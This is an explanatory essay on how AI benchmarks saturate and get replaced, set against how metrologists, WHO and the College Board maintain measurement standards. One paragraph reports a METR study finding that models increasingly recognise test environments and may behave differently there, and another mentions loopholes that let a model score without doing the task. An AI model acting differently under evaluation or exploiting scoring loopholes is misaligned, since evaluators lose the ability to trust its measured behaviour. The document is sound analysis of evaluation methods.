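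Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five best systems are level, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when S is at least 0.7. By that measure 29 of the 60 were, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

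The "nearly half" figure depends on a choice that could reasonably have been different. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks in the standard error with its square root, so they treat a benchmark with 500 tasks as if it had 22. If the best system scores 98 per cent on such a benchmark and the fifth-best scores 96, S is 0.86, which they would class as high. With all 500 tasks in the formula, S would be 0.03, which they would class as low. When they switched to the full number of tasks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the ranking is trustworthy, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

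The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a benchmark that systems have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 40 per cent.

With those limits in mind, the results on what speeds or slows saturation are still useful:

| Property | Result | How much weight it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five | The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors in a joint analysis |
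| Number of tasks | Larger benchmarks were less saturated | Partly built in, because the number of tasks enters the index |
| Secret tasks | No measurable difference from public ones | Only four of the 60 had secret tasks |
| Answer format | No difference between multiple choice and free answers | 28 benchmarks against 31, of similar age |
| Several languages | Less saturated than English-only ones | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
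| Tasks by experts | Less saturated at the same age | The groups differed in age, which makes the effect hard to isolate |
| Known faults | More saturated | These benchmarks were also 21 months older |

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. This is sensible, but it goes a little beyond what four benchmarks can support. Secrecy keeps the exact answers out of the training data, but it can't stop systems from getting better at the kind of task being tested.

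They name ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, among the expert-written benchmarks that had resisted saturation. But in March 2026, a month after the study appeared, The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated.

Saturation can also be good news. If every leading system masters a sound benchmark, those systems can do the task, and the only problem is that researchers can no longer use the benchmark to rank them.

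### When a company stops reporting

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It asked other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, until better tests were ready. OpenAI's method for detecting contamination had also found some cases in Pro, but they were fewer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

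The decision was well founded, and OpenAI published evidence that reflected badly on its own models as well as its competitors'. Still, one company had created the benchmark, competed on it and declared it finished. SWE-bench Verified was also one of the measures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, so the change interrupted a record used for safety as well as a ranking of models.

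Nobody else had to follow, and the research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 *SWE-bench Verified* tasks and publishes the results, but its page for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed". In February 2026, Epoch AI also substantially upgraded the software it uses to run the models, and a change like that can move scores even when the models and tasks stay the same.

The 2024 move from the original SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified was much closer to how a metrologist would replace a standard. Verified is a subset of the original tasks, so anyone with task-by-task results from an earlier run could calculate the system's Verified score without running it again. SWE-bench Pro uses different tasks, so its scores start a new series.

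### ARC-AGI and the conditions of the test

The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its ARC-AGI benchmark when systems do well on the old one. Versions 1 and 2 consist of puzzles designed to be unlike anything a system has seen. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best entry in its annual contest had solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that the best verified commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent.

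A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed 85 per cent, the mark for the contest's grand prize. That mark is at least a numerical condition, but it was for awarding a prize rather than retiring the benchmark. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so these scores don't depend on the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with a freely available model compressed to fit on four graphics processors.

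ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, while version 2 was still in the contest. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for the best AI systems. By September, some systems scored close to 100 per cent, depending on how they were run.

To play a game, an AI model needs a harness, the software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second type, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table's scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other two come from Faisal.

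| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC-AGI-3 saturated within six months of its release when models used the adapter. With the standard harness, the same three models are more than 20 points apart, and a fourth, Claude Fable 5.2, scores higher than all of them at 81.2 per cent. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its complaint was reasonable, since customers can also enable the two settings. ARC Prize's position is reasonable too, because a comparison between companies needs the same conditions for all of them.

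The SI second is defined for an unperturbed caesium atom, and every laboratory corrects its clock to that condition. Nobody has defined an equivalent condition for testing language models, so one model can have two correct scores under different test setups, and whether the benchmark is saturated depends on which score is used.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Each new version has changed what ARC Prize measures as well as how hard the test is. Metrologists replaced the astronomical second with the caesium second to measure the same quantity better, so they could require the two to agree. ARC Prize has no similar reason to require results from a test of invention to agree with results from a test of visual puzzles.

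### Cyber ranges that lasted months

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into computer networks without human help. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack takes 32 steps. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

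In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step hack, in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts each, the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of 21. The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of successes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16 without ever finishing.

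The institute responded by building harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in, so its builders couldn't know which route an attacker would take. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it took five months to build. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute expected it to hold out "for a lot longer".

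*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute's 1 December announcement, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what the public can make them do.

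Between one generation of models and the next, results on Zero Energy went from all failures to all successes. The jump is a clear enough warning about capabilities, but it gives only two levels for comparing models. Twelve successes in twelve attempts can't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, because a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of the same result. Time and cost might distinguish the two models for a while longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

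This retirement had simpler grounds than the others. A model beat one of the institute's own tests, so the institute built a harder one. Contamination is also less of a worry, because a model can't have memorised a route that nobody planted.

### Few systems take both tests

Metrologists would measure a new transition against caesium before adopting it as the replacement. The nearest equivalent for benchmarks is to run the same system on the old test and the new one. Some people have done this, but usually not as a planned part of a replacement.

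| System | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-1: about 45% | ARC-AGI-2: about 8% |
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1: about 20–34% | ARC-AGI-2: about 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified: 80.9% | SWE-bench Pro: 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench: 100% | ExploitBench with recent flaws: 39.0% |

The two small systems at the top won awards in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. The Claude figures come from Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, which concludes from them that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage. That doesn't follow, because SWE-bench Pro has different tasks, and if they are harder, scores would fall even for a model that had never seen either benchmark.

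ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, gives a somewhat cleaner comparison. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which kept the kind of task the same but made old answers useless. The 61-point drop may still be partly because recent flaws are harder to exploit. When a benchmark is rebuilt every few months, scores from different editions are comparable only if somebody runs the same models on consecutive editions.

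A system with a top score on the old test is also a poor choice for comparing the two tests. GPT-6 Astra would have scored 100 per cent even if it had been twice as capable. ARC-AGI-3 had the opposite problem at its launch, when the leading models had nearly saturated the previous version but scored below 1 per cent on the new one. Weaker systems that get a fair share of both tests right are more useful, and they are easiest to find before the old test saturates.

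The cyber ranges have the least overlap in the models tested on them. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the first two models to complete The Last Ones, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the three models that the institute ran on Zero Energy, and neither is among them. ARC Prize has the best practice here, because it still runs some new models on all three versions of its benchmark, even though two of the versions can no longer rank the leading models. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* covers one of these new models, which is from China.

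## What could fix a scale of AI capability in place of an atom?

A scale of AI capability would need an anchor that stays fixed, so that a score means the same thing from year to year. The second can survive a change of definition because atoms stay the same. A laboratory's measurement of strontium's frequency against caesium's applies to every strontium and caesium clock in the world. When testers run a few AI models on an old benchmark and its replacement, they learn how those models' scores relate, but the next generation may not fit the pattern.

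### How clocks and benchmarks go out of date

Optical clocks became more reproducible than any device that follows the caesium definition, but what they measure did not change. With an AI benchmark, the instrument stays the same while the models it measures improve until their abilities exceed the range of its scale.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is more urgent than redefining the second. If the CGPM puts off its decision until 2034, nearly everyone can go on using caesium. But a benchmark on which every leading model scores 98 per cent can no longer rank them, and the problem will get worse as models improve.

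A frequency ratio is the same for every competent laboratory, but the difficulty of a task depends on who or what attempts it. Most people find it harder to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads than to describe a photograph, while the reverse was true for a computer of the 1990s. How difficult a task is for an AI model depends largely on what developers trained the model on. Two careful laboratories that test different models can therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about which of two tasks is harder.

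Atoms also don't adapt to measurement. Caesium's frequency has stayed the same through seventy years of it, but AI developers see their models' scores and can train the next model on similar problems. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently there than in ordinary use. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the test environment looked fake.

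### Is capability a single quantity?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of software repairs can be presented modestly as a measure of skill at repairing software, but a scale of general capability involves a much larger claim because it assumes that such a quantity exists.

Some researchers think a common factor behind all benchmark scores could fix the scale. Such a factor would explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found some support for the idea. Across 19 models with public weights, the release date and how well the underlying model predicted ordinary text and code together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation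 in the ECI. It would be odd for text prediction, which involves no test questions, to help predict an arbitrary mixture of test scores so well.

Sceptics regard the score as a convention, with "capability" meaning whatever the makers of an index chose to average. They think the correlations prove little, because almost everything about AI models has improved over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies in the same way, because both grow with age. Ivanov's models came out over 18 months and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so newer and larger models could score better on everything without a single underlying ability.

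A more telling test is whether different measures speed up and slow down together. Epoch AI examined four measures and found that three accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. If so, which abilities rise together depends partly on what developers choose to train.

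A high index score is also weak evidence of how well a model does work outside the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Those two may still have done better than the other four, so the result doesn't rule out the common factor.

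The length of the second is a convention too, but the number the CGPM picks affects only the size of the unit. Good clocks will still show the same one of two intervals as longer. With AI models, the choice of tasks can decide which of two models ranks higher. The common factor is real enough that GPT-5 scores above GPT-2, a 2019 model, on nearly any test. The sceptics are closer to the truth about two leading models released in the same month, whose order can depend on the tasks chosen.

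An anchor can be useful without settling this debate, as long as it is stable over the years, gives different testers the same result and is relevant to what people want to know about AI.

### The time a skilled person needs

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this scale because ordinary benchmarks can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-2 would score zero on any test hard enough for o1.

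METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as having about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits the curve

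p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50 per cent, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 12 per cent of ten-hour tasks. The horizon describes task difficulty, and a model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

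Human time covers a far wider range than any percentage score. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long. People who have never heard of the benchmark can also understand a measure in hours of skilled work.

Human time is only a rough measure of difficulty for AI, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of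 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which is untested and could distort the doubling time too. For now, human time looks like a decent basis for measuring the speed of progress but a poor one for measuring a model's exact capability.

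It may also become less stable. METR's figures are for skilled people of the mid-2020s working without AI models to do the task for them. As more people rely on AI at work, testers may struggle to find people who can still do such tasks quickly without it.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also moved the tests to different software. The table gives some of the horizons before and after the revision, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

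| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new values lie within the old intervals, except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the scale stayed the same, as metrologists would require, because the intervals are so wide. METR points out that they show how far results might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have many tasks in common.

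METR's update lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', whereas changing every horizon by the same factor would in effect have changed only the size of the unit. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 to 59 times, although neither model had changed. Chance may account for part of this. But the physicists in Boulder made elaborate checks after a frequency ratio moved by one part in 10^16, while this ratio nearly quadrupled after an ordinary update. The horizons' doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

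METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty but considers the improvement worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is reasonable for a research group that wants the best current estimate. METR also ran 14 models on the revised suite and published both the old and new results, which is rare in AI testing. But a metrologist would not call a change in the quantity being measured a revision of the scale.

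The revised suite soon ran short of hard tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of older ones by less. Results had become more sensitive to curve-fitting choices because the best models were completing most of the tasks. On 8 May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

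That limit applied until the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose new suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

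Measuring how long people take on tasks of that length takes a lot of labor. If three people each did 30 week-long tasks, they would work 3,600 hours in total, or about two working years for one person. For even longer tasks, the scale starts to lose its meaning, because METR's tasks are for one person working alone, and METR (2026) notes that most projects that last months need people to work together.

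Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Knowing how long a person takes on such tasks helps little unless people also agree on what counts as success.

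### Frozen reference models

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had earlier figures for, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Testers could choose a few as permanent references, run them on every new benchmark and express other models' results relative to theirs.

A reference model would resemble the platinum kilogram, which fixed a scale because everybody agreed to use it. The model would be more stable, because a computer can check that its copies are identical, whereas the kilogram's copies drifted. A frozen model also can't have trained on tasks written after its release. If it does worse on a new test made of such tasks than on the old one, contamination can't have raised its new score and made the difference in difficulty look smaller.

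But identical weights don't guarantee identical results. METR ran five models on its original tasks with both its old and its new testing software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of the difference was random noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. A usable reference would therefore have to include the software, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the weights. It would also have to run on ordinary equipment. Ivanov left out one large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on his machine.

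The greater weakness of a frozen reference model is its limited range. Once the best models are far ahead of it, any test hard enough for them gives the reference a score near zero. Testers would then need a newer reference model, linked to the old one on tasks of middling difficulty, and later another. If each link had an independent uncertainty of 10 per cent, ten links would have a combined uncertainty of about 32 per cent. A frozen model could therefore hold the scale steady for a few years, but each replacement would make comparisons with the original reference less certain.

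### A permanent set of hidden tasks

Testers could instead write a large set of tasks and keep it secret permanently. The tasks would stay the same, and the answers would stay out of training data unless somebody leaked them. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the tasks there. When an outside company runs an open model, METR uses its private tasks only if the company agrees to keep no data. Testers may never find out about a leak, because the only sign of one is a rise in scores.

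Models can still outgrow a hidden test set, because secrecy doesn't make its tasks harder. Testers also can't repair a permanent set without changing it, which means it is no longer permanent. Within ten months of publishing its first results, METR had removed or updated 68 tasks, equal to two fifths of its original suite. Most of those changes addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the task.

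Results from hidden tasks are also harder to reproduce, because only the organisation that holds the tasks can run them. Other laboratories have to trust it, as they once had to trust the bureau that kept the kilogram in its vault. Giving them copies would make the results easier to check but would also make a leak more likely. The tasks would also become less relevant with age, since programming work from 2026 may be of little interest in 2040. Hidden tasks are more useful for checking whether a public score is inflated than for keeping a scale fixed over decades.

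### Problems with a calculated difficulty

Problems whose size anyone can set exactly come closer than any other kind of task to the reproducibility of an atom. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 1,048,575 for twenty. Such problems can be made larger without limit, they don't have to be kept secret, and every laboratory can check the answers.

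The size of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a poor guide to its difficulty. Anyone who knows the rule for ten discs can solve twenty with enough patience, and a model that can run programs needs only a few lines of code. A long puzzle mostly tests whether a system can repeat the same steps many times without a mistake.

Other problems get much harder with size, but how much harder depends on the best method anyone knows. Take a 20-digit number that is the product of two ten-digit primes. Finding those primes by trying every divisor takes up to ten billion steps, while a method that John Pollard published in 1975 takes roughly a hundred thousand. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, which people then expected to take millions of years. In 1994 volunteers factored it in about eight months, using some 1,600 computers and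 a method from the 1980s.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that any method for solving a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, but for most hard problems they know only the best method found so far. AI systems now help improve those methods. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The AI systems being measured could therefore shift a scale based on the known difficulty of mathematics.

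A scale based on factoring or puzzles would also be narrow, because skill at those tasks is weak evidence that a model can manage a project or give sound medical advice.

### How well a model predicts fixed text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow in a vast amount of text. To measure the result, they use text that they kept out of training and calculate the loss,

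L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If the correct tokens in a two-token text had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is e^L, here 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Loss is therefore also known as log-perplexity.

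In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

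Loss is useful as an anchor because it needs no human graders or answer key, and it still separates models that have reached the top score on other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, but OpenAI's record includes an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss. Loss must have a floor, since nobody can predict every name a programmer will choose, but the floor's value is unknown.

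Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token can't be compared directly. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character text equally well overall, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 250 for both. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.25 for both. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have made one when it changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

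A more serious problem is that loss does not capture all gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time, mainly through training after pretraining. Ivanov estimated that among open models with the same loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, would therefore not show up in the loss. It is uncertain whether the same share applies to the leading closed models.

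Critics also object that OpenAI measured loss on code, and newer models are trained on more code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because his estimate was about the same whether he used code, web pages or other text.

Developers could also manipulate the figure. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. If regulators set a minimum for a model's loss, developers would have a reason to make the loss look high.

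A fixed text can't be both public and permanently unseen by models. OpenAI's sample is private, so outsiders can't check the figures, and if the company published it, later models might train on it. Ivanov used text written after the training cutoffs of all 19 models. Anyone can collect such text, but it will need replacing for future models. Frozen reference models would help with the replacement, because testers could run them on both the old and new text to measure how much of any change in loss comes from the text.

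## How do fields without a physical constant replace a standard?

Many scales in medicine, education and engineering are not defined by a physical constant. Laboratories measure a clotting protein against a stored batch of reference ampoules, and schools compare pupils with other pupils. The organisations that maintain these scales need a new standard when the ampoules run out or the pupils change, and some have replaced theirs many times. Their work resembles AI testing more than timekeeping does, because their results can depend on the method and on who or what is tested.

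### A unit stored in ampoules

The weight of a biological medicine is often a poor guide to how strongly it acts. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore bases its International Units (IU) on stored preparations. A committee chooses one batch of material, usually freeze-dried and sealed in thousands of near-identical ampoules, and declares how many units each ampoule contains. The unit is defined by a physical object, as the kilogram once was, but laboratories use up the material by testing it. According to WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards*, the limited stocks mostly go to national control laboratories and manufacturers, which use them to calibrate their own standards for daily work.

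When a batch runs low, WHO looks for a replacement while it still has some of the old material. Laboratories in several countries test the old and new preparations side by side, using a range of methods. A collaborating centre analyses the results, and WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization gives the new preparation a value in the existing unit. WHO published new recommendations for this process in May 2026, replacing those of 2004 (WHO, 2026).

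The side-by-side tests measure the ratio of the new preparation's strength to the old one's. In one common method for factor VIII, a protein that blood needs to clot, a technician adds a diluted sample to plasma that has no factor VIII and times the clot. If the new preparation diluted 57-fold clots the plasma as fast as the old one diluted 50-fold, the new one is 57/50, or 1.14 times, as strong. The technician repeats the test at several dilutions, and the ratio should be the same each time. If the ratio varies with dilution, the two preparations act differently, and no single number relates their strengths.

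### Factor VIII from the first standard to the ninth

WHO established the first factor VIII standard in 1971 and soon needed another. *An International Collaborative Study of Factor VIII* describes how 15 laboratories tested the proposed replacement. Ten used a one-stage method, like the one described above, and five used a two-stage method, which splits the clotting reaction into two steps. Measured against the first standard, the new preparation contained 1.14 IU per ampoule.

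The laboratories also compared it with fresh plasma from healthy people, because one unit was supposed to be roughly the activity in a millilitre of average plasma. On that basis an ampoule contained only 1.05 units. *An International Collaborative Assay of Factor VIII Clotting Activity* reports that the participants settled on the mean of the two figures, 1.10.

An ampoule with 1.14 old units was now officially worth 1.10, so the unit had grown by 3.6 per cent (1.14/1.10). The continuity rule for the second would have required 1.14. The participants instead moved the unit part of the way back towards its intended size, the amount in one millilitre of average plasma. Their compromise is understandable, but it achieved neither continuity nor the intended size. Results on the new scale were about 3.5 per cent lower than before, and average plasma still contained about 1.05 units per millilitre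 instead of 1.

Twenty-six laboratories took part in the study for the third factor VIII standard, published in 1983. WHO had two candidates for the sixth and chose the one that gave slightly better agreement between laboratories and kept its strength better in storage, according to *A Collaborative Study to Establish the 6th International Standard for Factor VIII*. The committee accepted it in October 1998 at 8.5 IU per ampoule, much higher than 1.10 IU because each ampoule contained more factor VIII. *Haemophilia and factor VIII*, from Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), lists the ninth standard among the institute's projects.

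There have been eight replacements since 1971, and small errors can add up. If each had an independent random error of 2 per cent, the typical total drift would be about 6 per cent. If each had enlarged the unit by 3.6 per cent, as the first one did, the unit would now be a third larger than in 1971. Comparing each standard only with the one before would not reveal this. Laboratories can check for drift against stored ampoules of the early standards, as long as these haven't lost strength, or against fresh plasma, which varies from donor to donor.

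Standards kept by different organisations can also drift apart. For factor IX, another clotting protein, stocks of the WHO, European and US standards all ran low at about the same time. Gray, Pickering and colleagues (2008) describe a joint study in which thirty laboratories in fourteen countries tested candidates for all three replacements. A joint study can't prevent the unit from drifting, but it makes the same medicine much less likely to have different strengths on its European and American labels.

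### When two methods disagree

The choice of test method can matter more than replacing the standard. *Calibration of British standards for Factor VIII clotting activity* (1980) reports a gap of about 20 per cent between one-stage and two-stage results, which remained when laboratories used the same reagents. Leaving out the aluminium hydroxide treatment reduced the gap to below 10 per cent. When laboratories tested one plasma standard against another, they found no gap.

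The two methods agree when the sample resembles the standard, which is probably why they gave the same ratio for the first two WHO standards. They disagree when laboratories measure plasma against a concentrate, the purified form used as a medicine. WHO now has separate standards for plasma and for concentrates, which removes most of the problem for ordinary factor VIII.

The problem returned when drug companies began to modify the protein to make it last longer in the blood. *Assessing the Performance of Extended Half-Life Coagulation Factor VIII, FC Fusion Protein* compared two tests on 56 samples from 14 patients in Saudi Arabia taking one such drug. The chromogenic test, which measures a colour change instead of a clot, averaged 0.14 IU per millilitre, while the one-stage test averaged 0.08. In more than a third of the samples, the one-stage result was at most 60 per cent of the chromogenic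 result.

The two methods can disagree without either being faulty. The standard defines how much activity an ampoule of ordinary factor VIII contains, but it can't determine how much activity to assign to a modified protein that works better in one test than in another. Hospitals mostly use the one-stage test, according to *Clinical and Laboratory Approaches to Hemophilia A*, while the European Pharmacopoeia's reference method is chromogenic, so a hospital may measure a drug with a different test from the one used to label it. Unusual proteins also occur naturally. The same review reports disagreements in more than 30 per cent of tests on patients with milder haemophilia and certain mutations.

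Laboratories can calibrate the test with the drug itself. EMJ's *Product-Specific Calibration Improves FVIII Accuracy* (2026) reports that this made results for one long-lasting drug, efanesoctocog alfa, more accurate and more consistent between laboratories. But each product then comes close to having its own unit. ReFacto, an earlier modified factor VIII, measured within 10 per cent of its labelled strength against the manufacturer's own standard, but 21 to 31 per cent below the label against WHO's sixth standard.

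AI developers change their models at least as much as drug companies change proteins. The two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 also give different results, though both are reasonable methods.

### The SAT gets a new average

Tests of people often use a reference group as their anchor. The SAT, an American college admissions test, has two main parts, each scored from 200 to 800. The College Board, which owns the test, set the scale in the early 1940s so that the average test-taker scored 500. Half a century later, far more students from a much wider range of schools took the test, and the averages had fallen to about 425 in verbal and 480 in mathematics.

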